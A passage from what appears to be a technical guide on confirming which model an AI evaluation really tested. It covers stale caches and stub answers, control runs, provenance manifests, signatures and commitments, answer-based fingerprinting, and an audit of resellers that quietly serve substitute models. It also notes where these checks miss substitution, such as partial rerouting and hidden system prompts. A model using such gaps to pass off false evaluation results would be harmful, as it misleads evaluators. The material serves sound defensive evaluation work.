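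The last row probably shows the more common accident. Long, detailed answers sometimes hit the timeout, and the error handler then returns an empty string, while short refusals arrive in time. In this case 30 of the 300 harmful requests fail this way, but all 30 would have counted as unsafe, so a 10% failure rate cuts the unsafe rate in half. The harness should count empty answers separately and repeat those requests. Zhu and colleagues recommend stopping the evaluation when an API it depends on is interrupted.

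### How a cache returns another system's answers

The harness combines some of a request's details into a *cache key*, often by hashing them, and uses the key to decide whether a stored reply fits a new request. Two requests that differ only in a detail left out of the key have the same key, so the second gets the first one's answer.

lmms-eval documents two caches. The older one keeps a folder for each model and identifies each answer in it only by the task name and the question's ID. If an evaluator runs a test, adds a system prompt that tells the model to refuse chemistry questions, and runs the test again, the cache can return all the old answers. The two scores will then be identical, and the evaluator may conclude that the system prompt has no effect. The folder's name comes from the task names and a "best-effort" description of the model, such as its version. The documentation doesn't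 mention the network address, so if a stub and the real service had the same model name, the cache could return the stub's old replies even though their addresses differed.

lmms-eval's newer cache adds the generation settings and a hash of the task's configuration to the key. It stores no answers from requests with a temperature above 0, and it rejects empty replies. A blank stub therefore can't fill this cache with its output, but a stub with a fixed refusal can.

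Promptfoo, a program for testing prompts, had a similar gap. It lets users connect their own Python code as the model, and two tests of such code with the same prompt text but different variables could share a stored answer. In August 2024, *fix: include vars in python provider cache key* (typpo, 2024) added the variables to the key. Promptfoo's *Caching* now lists context variables among the parts of its keys, where they apply. In a less serious case, minimi-kei reported that the LM Evaluation Harness failed to create a cache file if the file's name contained a space or slash, which would waste time but not return a wrong answer.

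*Inference Validation for Regulated AI* (Akre, Bobalo and Dobbali, 2026) describes Runway, a program that measures how fast models run on different hardware, and gives a good rule for reusing stored results. Anything that changes a result must change either the path where Runway stores it or a fingerprint that Runway compares before reusing it. Runway records the configuration of the serving software but doesn't compare it, so users who change a setting have to give the run a new experiment name. If they forget, Runway could return the old numbers. In one of the company's own tests, a single setting changed the speed by a factor of 2.55.

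| Tool | What identifies a stored result | Change that could bring back an old one |
|---|---|---|
| lmms-eval, older cache | Task name and question ID, in a folder for each model | New system prompt, temperature or output limit |
| lmms-eval, newer cache | Model name and arguments, question, generation settings, task configuration | New weights saved in the same place under the same name |
| promptfoo's Python connection before the 2024 fix | No test variables | New variables with the same prompt text |
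| UK AISI's Inspect | Model name and address, messages, settings, tools, repetition number | An alias that now points to a new checkpoint |
| Runway | Data, hardware, model, software version, load and some test settings | New serving configuration without a new experiment name |

The weights are the hardest part to include in the cache key, because a harness that calls a hosted model has only the model's name. A harness that loads the weights itself can include more. According to Hugging Face's *Lighteval documentation*, Lighteval starts a new cache whenever the weights, revision, quantization or generation settings change. For hosted models, it is safest to turn off the response cache for the final run, or to start with an empty cache and use it only to resume an interrupted run.

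*Prompt caching* is different and usually harmless, because the provider reuses its stored processing of the input but still generates a new answer. UK AISI's documentation shows a usage report for 13,684 tokens, of which 11,442 were input tokens read from the provider's cache and 509 were output tokens that the model generated for this request.

### How MLPerf detects caching

MLPerf Inference, an industry benchmark of how fast computer systems run AI models, has dealt with this problem since 2019. Its rules prohibit caching queries and intermediate data, because a system that returns stored answers would look faster than it is. Many competitors use proprietary software that reviewers can't inspect, so the check has to rely on the system's external behavior.

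*MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) describes a caching test that uses LoadGen, a program that sends the test questions and measures the response times. LoadGen first sends questions that are all different, then sends duplicates. If the system handles the duplicates significantly faster, it is probably storing results. For example, if each answer takes two seconds, a system without a cache should need about 2,000 seconds to answer 1,000 questions, even if they are all the same. A system with a cache could answer the same question 1,000 times in a few seconds.

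MLPerf also replaces its standard data set with a custom one, so a system can't use stored results for the public questions. Another check covers accuracy, because LoadGen doesn't normally record the answers during a speed test, and a fast stub could otherwise do very well.

These tests can cause the kind of accident described earlier. MLPerf's instructions tell competitors to start a compliance test by copying a settings file into the folder where the benchmark runs. If they forget to delete the file afterwards, their next run will also be a compliance test, even if they intended an ordinary run. LoadGen does log that it found the file.

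Evaluators who apply the duplicate test to a language model have to allow for prompt caching, which shortens the wait for the first token of the response when a prompt is repeated. The model still needs time to write the rest of the answer, so the time between the first and last tokens is a better measure. The questions should also need answers of similar length, or the comparison will mostly measure length.

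### Running the controls

Laboratory scientists run a *negative control*, a sample that should give no result, and a *positive control*, a sample that should give a known result. In an evaluation, a known stub and a known model can serve as these controls. Both should go through the same harness, settings and grader as the intended system.

For the negative control, the evaluator runs one stub that returns nothing and another that returns a fixed refusal. Their scores are the *null baseline*, the score possible without a model. A result close to this baseline needs an explanation, and publishing both shows readers how much of the result a stub could match. The evaluator can also time the stubs. Xilinx's *Performance* describes measuring the delay from the rest of the system by timing a "Fake model" that does no work. If a real model seems equally fast, it probably isn't running.

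The positive control should be a model with a well-established score on the same test and, for a safety test, one known to fail. An open model that readily answers harmful requests should get a bad score. If it gets a good one, something between the model and the final score is losing or misreading its answers. A safe model is a poor choice because it would score well even if the grader ignored its answers. The positive control tests the pipeline but not the connection to the intended model, because running the control requires changing that connection.

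The evaluator can check that a live model is answering by adding a short task with new random content to each prompt. The task could be to begin the answer with an eight-character code in reverse order, or with the sum of two random four-digit numbers. Asking for the code unchanged is weaker, because a stub that echoes the prompt would pass. The check works best on about twenty real test questions, because a separate probe may take a different route. If the cache key contains the prompt, the new text forces a fresh call. If it doesn't, an old answer comes back without the right code or sum, which reveals the cache. Any live model that can do the task will pass, including the wrong checkpoint. The extra request can also change how a model answers, so these answers should be left out of the score.

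Repeated sampling can reveal a stub or cached answer without changing the question. At a temperature of 1, ten requests for a 200-word story should give ten different stories. If the model's most likely text has probability p, the chance that all ten match is at most p⁹, which is about 0.2% even for p = 0.5. Short refusals don't work for this test, because a model that gives the same sentence 95% of the time will give it ten times in a row in about 60% of trials (0.95¹⁰).

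Variation among repeated answers doesn't prove that they are new. Inspect caches a separate answer for each repetition, so ten old answers can all differ. The evaluator should compare the answers with those from the previous run. Long answers at temperature 1 that match an earlier run word for word almost certainly came from a cache.

The remaining evidence comes from timing and billing. A model that writes 100 tokens a second needs about five seconds for a 500-token answer and one second for a 100-token answer. Cached and stub replies usually arrive in milliseconds, whatever their length, unless someone has added a delay.

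| Check | Live model | Stub | Stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two fresh random numbers | Correct sum | Blank, fixed text or an echo | No correct sum, unless the new numbers forced a fresh call |
| Ten long answers at temperature 1 | All different | Identical, or a few texts that recur | Identical, or exact matches with an earlier run |
| Time compared with length | Longer answers take longer | Nearly constant and very short | Nearly constant and very short |
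| Provider's usage record | Output tokens agree with the saved answers | No usage | No new usage for these answers |

The provider's billing page is better evidence than the token counts inside a reply, because a stub can invent those counts and a cache can return old ones. If 300 saved answers contain 120,000 output tokens, including any hidden reasoning the provider charges for, the billing page should show at least that many for the run. Retries can push the number higher. If the page shows 84,000, 30% of the output was not generated and billed through that account during the run. The evaluator can look for the missing output among the fastest replies and keep the results with the run record.

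## Recording which system was tested

The specification describes the system that the evaluator meant to test. A *provenance manifest* is a machine-readable record of the weights, settings, software and endpoint that actually produced a result. If someone questions the result a year later, when the server is gone and the alias points to another checkpoint, the manifest may be the only remaining evidence of which system ran.

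Most published results come with little information about which system was tested. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 200,000 results, over 98% of which did not identify the platform that ran the model. About 71% of the entries came from alphaXiv, a site for research papers, so the figure mostly reflects what papers leave out. The evaluators may have had better notes that they never published.

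Missing details make errors hard to explain afterwards. When Batzner and colleagues repeated some tests from HELM, Stanford University's benchmark collection, they found that the official answers from the open model Pythia were empty on one reasoning test and had all scored zero. Their own copy of Pythia wrote answers, which scored low but above zero. They attribute the empty answers to how the model was served, but note that a record without serving details can show such a discrepancy without showing its exact cause.

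### What the manifest contains

The values in a manifest should come from the run itself, because a script that copies a temperature of 1.0 from the specification will record 1.0 even when the server used 0.

| Field | What to record | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of every weight file, plus repository and revision | The folder that the server loaded |
| Adapter | Hash, declared base model and scaling number, or "none" | The same folder, plus a comparison with and without the adapter |
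| Tokenizer and chat template | Hash of each, and the full token sequence for one question | The same folder, and the server's log |
| Precision | Precision of the weights and of the calculations | The running server |
| Serving software | Version, launch options and tool-call parser | The server's startup log |
| System prompt | Full text, or a hash if it is secret | The request as sent |
| Sampling and reasoning | Temperature, reasoning effort, output limit, number of attempts | The settings that the server received |
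| Endpoint and provider | Address, gateway, cloud platform, any special account status | The request as sent, and the account page |
| Model names | Requested and returned name for every answer | Raw requests and replies |
| Times | Start and end of the run, and the time of each answer | The harness |
| Harness | Version, code revision, unsaved changes, package versions | The harness |
| Cache | On or off, and how many answers came from a cache or an earlier run | The harness |
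| Controls | Scores of the stubs and the known model, and results of the random-number check | Separate runs through the same harness |

The requested and returned model names need separate fields. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026), which lists changes to the Inspect harness, notes that requests for the retired name "deepseek-v4-flash" now go to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. A manifest with only the requested name would identify a model that no longer handles those requests. Some services return no name. In that case, the returned-name field should stay blank, because a script that copies the requested name into it records a match that nobody observed.

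The harness version can affect which model produces a score. Before version 0.3.277, released on October 6, 2026, Inspect had a fault in the component that runs Hugging Face models. If requests for two models arrived at the same time, it could run both with the first request's model and settings. Checking the hashes of the weight files would not have revealed the error, because the files themselves were correct. Recording the harness version lets an evaluator pick out the runs that may be affected instead of having to suspect all of them.

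Restarting a run can also mix answers from two systems. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect tries to reuse completed answers when an evaluator retries an interrupted run. If the first attempt used the wrong endpoint and someone corrected it before the retry, the final score combines answers from both systems. The cache field should therefore also count answers reused from earlier runs.

Here is a short manifest for the fictional Corvid 3 and its test of hazardous knowledge, with shortened hashes:

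```yaml
weights:        corvid-3-helpful-2026-11-20, 12 files, sha256 7b1e...c904
adapter:        none
tokenizer:      sha256 03fa...91d2
chat_template:  sha256 e85c...2b70
precision:      16-bit, read from running server
server:         vLLM, revision 5d20...ae17
system_prompt:  version 3, sha256 b6a9...470f
settings:       temperature 1, high effort, 32000 tokens, 1 attempt
endpoint:       internal test server, no gateway, no fallback
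name_requested: corvid-3-helpful-2026-11-20
name_returned:  same in 200 of 200 answers
time_utc:       2026-11-24 09:02 to 10:47
harness:        Inspect 0.3.287, revision 81bb...3e6c, no unsaved changes
cache:          off, 0 answers from earlier runs
controls:       blank stub 0/200, fixed refusal 0/200,
                known model 118/200 (expected 112-126), fresh sums 20/20
answers_file:   sha256 c41d...08ea
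```

The last line ties the manifest to the saved answers. Without it, someone could attach a correct manifest to the wrong set of results, which is easy to do by accident when two runs have similar folder names.

### Hashes, signatures and public logs

SHA-256, the hash function in the example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one bit of a 140-gigabyte weight file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A hash in a manifest therefore identifies one specific file, even if someone later renames or moves it.

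A signature connects the record to a signer, who creates it with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign models. (OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group.) The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes, so one signature covers the weights, configuration and tokenizer. To verify a model, the program checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the new hashes with the signed list (Sigstore, *model_signing*).

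The verifier also needs to know whose key it is. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* lists several options, from a bare key, which carries no name, to a certificate from a recognized authority. With the open-source service Sigstore, the signer can instead log in through an existing account. The verifier specifies which account and login provider to expect, so a valid signature from anyone else fails the check.

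An evaluator who records the hash of a manifest in a public log on the day of the run can later prove that the manifest existed by then. Anyone can read the log, and its operator may only add to it. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until one hash, the *root*, covers the whole log. Altering an old entry changes the root, so anyone who saved the earlier root can detect the change. Checking that one entry is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes (2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000).

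These checks can all succeed while a different model answers the questions. Signing verifies only the files in a folder, although Google (2025) writes that it lets users verify that the model an application uses is the one its developers created. If the evaluator verifies Corvid 3's folder on one machine and the harness sends its questions to another machine running a different model, the verification succeeds but the score is wrong. Checking the signature when the server loads the weights reduces this risk, but someone still has to show that the answers came from that server. Stronger evidence has to come from the machine itself, for example as hardware-signed statements.

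Signatures and logs can't correct a false record. If an engineer writes down the wrong checkpoint and signs the manifest, the signature only identifies the engineer. A public log also can't reveal runs that nobody entered, so an evaluator could run a test five times and log only the best result.

The folder check can also let unsigned files through. The signer can leave files such as the README off the signed list, and Sigstore's *Releases* describes an option that makes the verifier ignore any file not on that list. This is convenient when the folder contains stray notes, but an unsigned chat template would pass too, and the serving program might load it, so evaluators should leave the option off.

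Hashes can also raise false alarms. Sigstore's library can hash whole files or pieces of files, but it can't yet hash individual weight matrices. If an operator repackages the same weights from twelve files into eight, the signature no longer matches. The operator then has to sign the new files and record how they were made from the old ones.

### What the tools of 2026 record

No widely used tool produces the whole manifest, because model-signing tools describe files and evaluation tools describe runs.

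NVIDIA signs every model in its NGC catalog using the OpenSSF model signing format. Evaluators who download one can confirm that they have the files NVIDIA published, including the weights, tokenizer and any chat template in the folder. The format has room for extra details, but these were not yet supported when Maruseac and colleagues introduced it in June 2025.

The signature uses the *in-toto statement* format, which attaches a claim to a list of files and their hashes. Other claims about a model can use the same format. In a post about how these might fit together, a developer called ralphbean lists provenance under SLSA, a software supply-chain security framework, which describes how the model was built, and a bill of materials, which lists training data and other components. A tester could also sign a statement that links a score to the model's hash. Ralphbean asks whether the model's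 signature should include the hashes of these other statements. If it does, every new test result requires a new signature, but if it doesn't, someone can drop an unfavorable result and the signature won't show that it is missing. *Signing ML Artifacts*, a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, says that OpenSSF's library aims to support signed provenance in a future release.

Inspect's log comes closest to a full record of a run. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists fields for the model name, network address, settings, package versions, token usage and fallbacks. The log also has fields for the revision of the evaluation code and for whether the folder contained unsaved changes, in which case the revision doesn't fully identify the code. If someone changes a setting during the run, the log can record the change, when it was made and who made it. The log has no dedicated field for the hash of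 the weights, the tokenizer or the chat template, but evaluators can put these in a free-form metadata field.

By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests and replies only for the first few calls to each model and for errors, so an oddity in the 150th reply may be lost unless the evaluator turns on full logging. The log file can also be edited. Inspect's functions for editing scores and tags keep a history of changes, but a script can change other fields and save the file without one. Hashing the finished log and giving the hash to someone else makes such changes detectable.

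Every Eval Ever is a database and a common format for results from papers, leaderboards and harnesses. It has fields for the evaluator, the model, the platform or serving software, and the settings. Very few are mandatory, because Batzner and colleagues wanted to include older results that a strict format would exclude. The format has a place for a hash of the file of individual answers, but no dedicated field for a hash of the weights. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* from July 2026, one contributor asks for a mandatory field for how the model was deployed, with a link to the weights if they are public. Another asks how to submit results from systems that route between models, and is told that support is planned.

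Converting a log into this format can lose evidence. The converter for Inspect may replace the requested model name, such as "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini", with one based on the name returned with the answers, such as "openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". The new name is more precise, but a reader can no longer compare it with the requested one. If the converter for the LM Evaluation Harness can't find a numeric score for an answer, it gives the answer zero and marks it wrong, so a missing score looks like a failure by the model. Evaluators should keep the original logs and use the converted record as an index to them.

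Hugging Face, which hosts many open models, launched Community Evals in February 2026 to show benchmark scores on a model's own page. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to send a score there with a link to the full record. Hugging Face can mark a score as verified if the evaluation ran on its own computing service with a supported harness. Verification makes an invented score much less likely, but the score appears beside the newest files in the repository, which the developer may have changed since the run.

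| Tool | What it covers | What it leaves to trust |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | Hashes of the model's files, and the signer | Whether those files answered, and all settings at run time |
| SLSA provenance | How someone built the model | The builder's honesty, and everything about the test |
| Inspect log | Names, address, settings, harness version, fallbacks, answers | Which weights were behind the name, and whether anyone edited the log |
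| Every Eval Ever | Evaluator, model name and score; platform and settings if known | Most serving details, and the accuracy of the original report |
| Verified score on Hugging Face | That the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's service | Whether the files now on the page are the ones tested |

For an open model, an evaluator can get most of the manifest by verifying the signature as the server loads the files, then copying the signed hashes into the Inspect log's metadata. The evaluator still needs a short script to record the precision, launch options and control results.

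### Closed models

An outside evaluator can't hash the weights of a closed model, so the entries for weights, precision and serving software rely on what the provider reports. The evaluator can still record everything it sends to the provider and receives back.

A provider can offer more than its word by making a *commitment* before the test. It writes a description m of the system, including the hashes of the weight files, the precision, the system prompt, the classifier version and the fallback rule. It then picks a long random number r and publishes

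c = SHA-256(r followed by m)

After the test, the provider shows r and m to an auditor, who computes the hash and compares it with c. The provider can't switch to a different description after seeing the scores, because it would need another r and m with the same hash. Until the provider reveals r and m, outsiders can't learn anything useful about the system from c.

The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the description. If they knew everything in it except the precision, reasoning setting and classifier version, and these had 3, 4 and 10 possible values, a laptop could hash all 120 combinations in a fraction of a second and find the one that matches. Putting a 256-bit random number in front makes this search infeasible.

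A provider could also publish a hash of its weight files, because the files are too large and unpredictable for anyone to guess from the hash. If o1's system card had given hashes for both the checkpoint used in the preparedness tests and the released model, readers would have seen on the first day that the two differed. They could not have told how much the difference mattered, since retraining a model and merely repacking its files both change the hash. With an open-weight model such as Llama 4 Maverick, anyone could have compared a published hash of the tested version with the hash of the downloaded files.

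A commitment has to be specific to one test. Otherwise a provider with five candidate checkpoints could publish five commitments and later reveal whichever suited it. The provider can put the name of the test and the date beside c in a public log that allows only one commitment per test. Someone also has to confirm that the hashes in m belong to real weights. That requires an auditor with access to the provider's machines, unless the provider eventually releases the model.

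The evaluator also has to connect the commitment to the answers. Many providers give each request an identifier, and since version 0.3.277 Inspect saves these even when it doesn't keep the raw replies. Version 0.3.280 also saves the response headers, the technical details sent with each reply. After the run, the evaluator can send the provider the list of identifiers and ask for a signed statement that the checkpoint in the commitment handled all of them. Unlike a general assurance that the right model was served, this statement would require an engineer to look up the actual requests, which could reveal an accidental reroute. The provider could still lie or make a mistake.

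*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a more thorough version in which the provider signs every output and ties it to a particular model version. The proposal also covers training data, weight signing and checks on quantization. It was submitted as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, and expired in October 2026 without becoming a standard. There is no public sign that any major provider makes commitments of this kind for the checkpoints it gives to testers.

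Until providers do, a tester can use the access agreement to ask for the signed statement. The request has to come before the run, because the provider may delete its routing records within weeks. Testers who require the provider to keep no prompts or answers, as ARC Prize does, should make an exception for the request identifier and the checkpoint name, since neither reveals a test question.

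## Identifying a model from its answers

An evaluator who can't get a signed statement from the provider can still examine the model's answers. Models answer the same question in measurably different ways, and these differences can reveal a substitute. Asking the model for its name is simpler but much less reliable.

### Asking a model its name

A language model can give its own name only if its training or system prompt supplied that name. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) asked 27 models 77 questions such as "Who are you?", and 7 of the models misstated who they were or who had made them. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, which is almost the same share.

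Li and colleagues compared the confused models' writing with that of other models, found clear differences, and concluded that the wrong names were hallucinations rather than signs of a copied model. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) usually attributes the wrong names to training on text written by other companies' models, most often OpenAI's. Both explanations can be true, because a model trained on ChatGPT's answers may learn to call itself ChatGPT and still write differently. Under either explanation, an endpoint may be serving the intended model even if it gives the wrong name.

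A correct name is also weak evidence of which model answered. An operator can put any name in the system prompt. Most models know only their family, so a wrong checkpoint from the right family would pass a name check. Only one of the models that Pasquini and colleagues tested knew its exact version. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models gave the correct family in 314 of 320 trials but never their exact name.

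Self-identification can also change from one version to the next. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) hid questions about identity in stories, puzzles and images and asked up to three follow-up questions. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which the model directly claimed a wrong identity ranged from 0% to 82%. It was 61% for Kimi K2.5 but 11% for Kimi K2.6, and 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus but 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain reached the models through OpenRouter and assumed that it served the right ones, so they would have counted an answer from a substituted model as confusion about identity.

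Other models have recently become good at recognizing the source of a text. In *Know Thyself* (2025), models asked which of ten models wrote a passage did about as well as chance. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gave frontier models one story, news article or op-ed at a time, each written by one of 34 models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the correct developer for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models.

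This is an easy first check, but it identifies the company rather than the checkpoint. Accuracy was at most 35% for texts from the eight other developers. The models usually mistook Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 for Claude, so an endpoint that served Kimi K3 under Claude's name would probably pass.

### LLMmap

*Fingerprinting* uses a standard set of questions, called *probes*, instead of a single question. The tester sends the probes to known models, converts the answers into numbers and stores the results. The tester then does the same with the unknown endpoint and looks for the closest stored result. A good probe gets different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model under different settings. "What is 2 + 2?" is a poor probe because every model gives the same answer.

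Pasquini and colleagues started with about 50 candidate probes and searched for a combination that worked well together. They ended up with eight. Useful kinds of probe include:

- questions about the model, such as "Who created you?"
- harmful requests, because models word their refusals differently
- questions with a moral or political side, such as "Is climate change real?"
- sentences that mix languages

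A model's wrong answer about its identity can still help identify it, as long as the model gives that answer consistently. Phi-3-mini calls itself GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium gives its real family name, so asking each model what it is distinguishes the two.

LLMmap converts each probe and answer into *embeddings*, lists of 1,024 numbers that represent the meaning of a text. A small neural network then combines all eight pairs into one list of 384 numbers, the fingerprint. In training, the network learns to give similar fingerprints to answers from one model under different system prompts, and different fingerprints to answers from different models. To compare fingerprints u and v, LLMmap computes their cosine similarity,

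cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. The tool reports the stored model with the highest value.

To make the method work under unknown system prompts, Pasquini and colleagues simulated 75 applications for each of 42 models, varying the system prompts, temperatures and surrounding software. They tested it on system prompts not used in training. A version that could choose only among the 42 models was right 95% of the time, and three probes were enough to reach 90%. The version with stored fingerprints was right 91% of the time. When they left a model out of training and added its fingerprint to the database afterwards, accuracy for that model averaged 81%.

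The 81% figure matters most to an evaluator because new models appear faster than anyone retrains the tool. A model with no stored fingerprint is a bigger problem because the closest match is always wrong. An extra step to detect such models was right about 82% of the time. An unreleased checkpoint has no public fingerprint, so its tester would need to record one from a server that the developer vouches for.

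Closely related models are also hard to tell apart. The lowest accuracy, about 85%, was for Llama 3 70B, which the tool confused with Smaug, a fine-tuned version of the same model. An evaluator who has loaded the wrong fine-tune faces the same problem.

### One-word answers

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses much simpler probes and fingerprints a model by how often it gives each answer. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 tries. Claude Sonnet 5 most often answered 47 and Llama 3.3 most often answered 53, while GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

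Bruckner gave models ten tasks, including picking a number, color, animal or city and flipping a coin, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, for 40 combinations of task and language. Most models received each prompt 30 times at temperature 1, and expensive ones received it 15 times. Collecting the 326,047 answers from 165 models on OpenRouter cost $34.44.

To compare two models on one prompt, Bruckner uses the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If P and Q are the two models' answer frequencies, it is

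JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

where H is entropy, a measure in bits of how spread out the answers are. The result is 0 for identical frequencies and 1 for models that never give the same answer. Suppose one model always says 42 and another says 42 and 37 equally often. Their entropies are 0 and 1. The average of the two has 42 at 75% and 37 at 25%, with an entropy of 0.811, so the divergence is 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311. The distance between two models is the average over all prompts.

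Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves. The median distance between two halves from the same model was 0.140, compared with 0.463 between answers from different models. A tester has to choose the distance above which answers count as coming from a different model. A lower cutoff catches more substitutes but raises more false alarms. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the cutoff where the false-alarm rate equals the share of substitutes missed.

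| Prompts used | Queries, at 15 per prompt | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

These rates are probably too optimistic for comparing a reseller with the official service, because both halves came from the same mix of hosts. For the 31 models where Bruckner could compare different hosts, the median distance rose to 0.227, and the chance that a wrong model looks more distant than the right one fell from 97% to 88%.

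In 10 of 34 such comparisons, the same model on two hosts was further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner overstates this as a bigger difference than two distinct models typically show. For example, the distance between GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 on OpenAI's own service was 0.392, which is below the median for different models. Quantization or an update at one host could explain such gaps.

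The most striking match was Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model. The distance between its answers and those of an open-weight Qwen3 model was 0.141, about the same as between two halves of one model's answers. The fingerprint can't show whether Writer built Palmyra X5 on Qwen's weights or something along the route sent the requests to Qwen.

Fingerprints go out of date when a developer updates a model, so testers have to record new ones. Bruckner did not measure drift over several months. The method also requires the model to answer without hidden reasoning, so Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning can't be turned off, including some flagship models. Testers also have to switch off any response cache, because repeated copies of one stored answer would look like a very strong preference.

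### Tool choices

Many providers add their own system prompts, which can change a model's wording enough to make the right model look like a substitute. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) therefore compares which tools a model chooses. In a typical probe, the model has to schedule a meeting and can choose among several calendar tools that do the same job. Models have stable preferences among such tools, apparently from their training. Wang and colleagues shuffle the tools and keep their descriptions similar in length so that order and length don't affect the choice.

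AgentProv doesn't search a database of models. It tests whether an endpoint makes the same choices as a trusted copy of the claimed model, using 20 tasks with 50 tries each. Up to a scaling factor, the distance is

T = sum of (reference's share − endpoint's share)²

over every tool in every task. If the reference picks three calendars 80%, 15% and 5% of the time and the endpoint picks them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time, that task contributes 0.09 + 0.0625 + 0.0025 = 0.155.

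To test whether T is larger than chance would explain, AgentProv pools the choices from both sources for each task, splits them at random into two groups and recomputes T. It repeats this 1,000 times and flags the endpoint if the real T is larger than 95% of the shuffled values. This should give about 5% false alarms when the two sources don't differ. In a test of 36 open models, AgentProv told all 630 pairs apart and never flagged a model compared with itself. The 1,000 queries cost less than a dollar at typical prices.

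Wang and colleagues then added system prompts to five models without changing the weights, so every flag was a false alarm. The prompts were a single space, "You are a helpful assistant." and a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens.

| Test | What it compares | False alarms (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentProv | Tool choices | 1 (7%) |
| Adapted version of LLMmap | Embeddings of the answers | 3 (20%) |
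| Rank-based uniformity test | Token probabilities | 8 (53%) |
| Model Equality Testing | The text itself | 10 (67%) |

Fifteen comparisons are too few to estimate AgentProv's rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 32%. Its advantage over the last two tests is large enough to take seriously, but the one over LLMmap could easily be chance.

Hidden prompts are also common. Wang and colleagues found that 44% of 75 OpenRouter endpoints reported a different number of input tokens than the official chat template should produce.

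Because AgentProv ignores system prompts, it could pass an endpoint that has the right weights but isn't the system the evaluator intended to test. For example, the specified system might have no system prompt, while the endpoint adds "refuse anything about chemistry". The token count could reveal the extra text, so it helps to use both checks.

AgentProv can also miss partial rerouting. It flagged the endpoint when GPT-4o-mini answered 60% of the requests meant for GPT-4o, but not when it answered 50%. It would therefore almost certainly miss another model giving 8% of the answers, the fallback rate that Artificial Analysis found for Claude Fable 5.

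A model update can change this fingerprint a little or a lot. The three Hermes models, which share a fine-tuning recipe but have different base models, each stayed closer to its own base than to the other two. A version of Qwen3 trained to reason was about 14 times further from the other Qwen3 models than they were from one another. A large distance can therefore come from a new version of the right model.

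### Fingerprints that owners plant

A model's owner can also create a fingerprint on purpose. Pasquini and colleagues describe methods in which the owner trains the model further to give a particular response to secret trigger questions. The owner can later send those questions to a suspicious service and check for that response. In *UTF*, Cai, Yu and colleagues (2025) build such fingerprints from tokens that the model rarely saw in training. They note that earlier methods often need a lot of computing power or direct access to the weights.

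An outside evaluator can't plant a fingerprint, as Bruckner points out, and can use one only if the owner shares the triggers. An owner trying to catch theft also wants the fingerprint to survive later fine-tuning, so every descendant of the model may carry it, whereas an evaluator needs one that distinguishes between checkpoints. A developer could plant a different fingerprint in each checkpoint it sends out for testing, but the extra training would slightly change the model under test. Comparing file hashes is simpler when someone has access to the files.

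### The audit of unofficial resellers

Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap on resellers that researchers had relied on for published work. They call these services *shadow APIs*, which they define as resellers that provide access with their own credentials, get around regional restrictions and don't disclose where they send requests. The definition excludes OpenRouter and official cloud platforms such as Azure.

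They began with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences. Of these, 92 called language models through an API, and 21 of the 92 used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the addresses of those shadow APIs, which led to more code, more resellers and eventually the 17 services and 187 papers mentioned earlier. Peer-reviewed venues had accepted 116 of the 187 papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote the latest version of their paper.

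The researchers first added newer models to LLMmap, for a total of 60. Between September and December 2025 they tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, which they call A, E and H. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched the wrong model. Another three matched the right model, but at more than 1.25 times the official service's distance.

| Sold as | Closest match | Reseller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A and E |
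| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An older DeepSeek-V3 | A |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A and H |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A and E |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |

These mismatches probably don't all have the same cause. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with a small open model would save money, and reseller H's version also did much worse on the AIME mathematics test. But H sold GPT-5-mini for about a fifth of OpenAI's price for GPT-5, so serving GPT-5 instead would normally lose money. LLMmap may have confused the two related models. DeepSeek-Reasoner and DeepSeek-Chat were the thinking and non-thinking modes of the same model, so a dropped setting could explain that mismatch.

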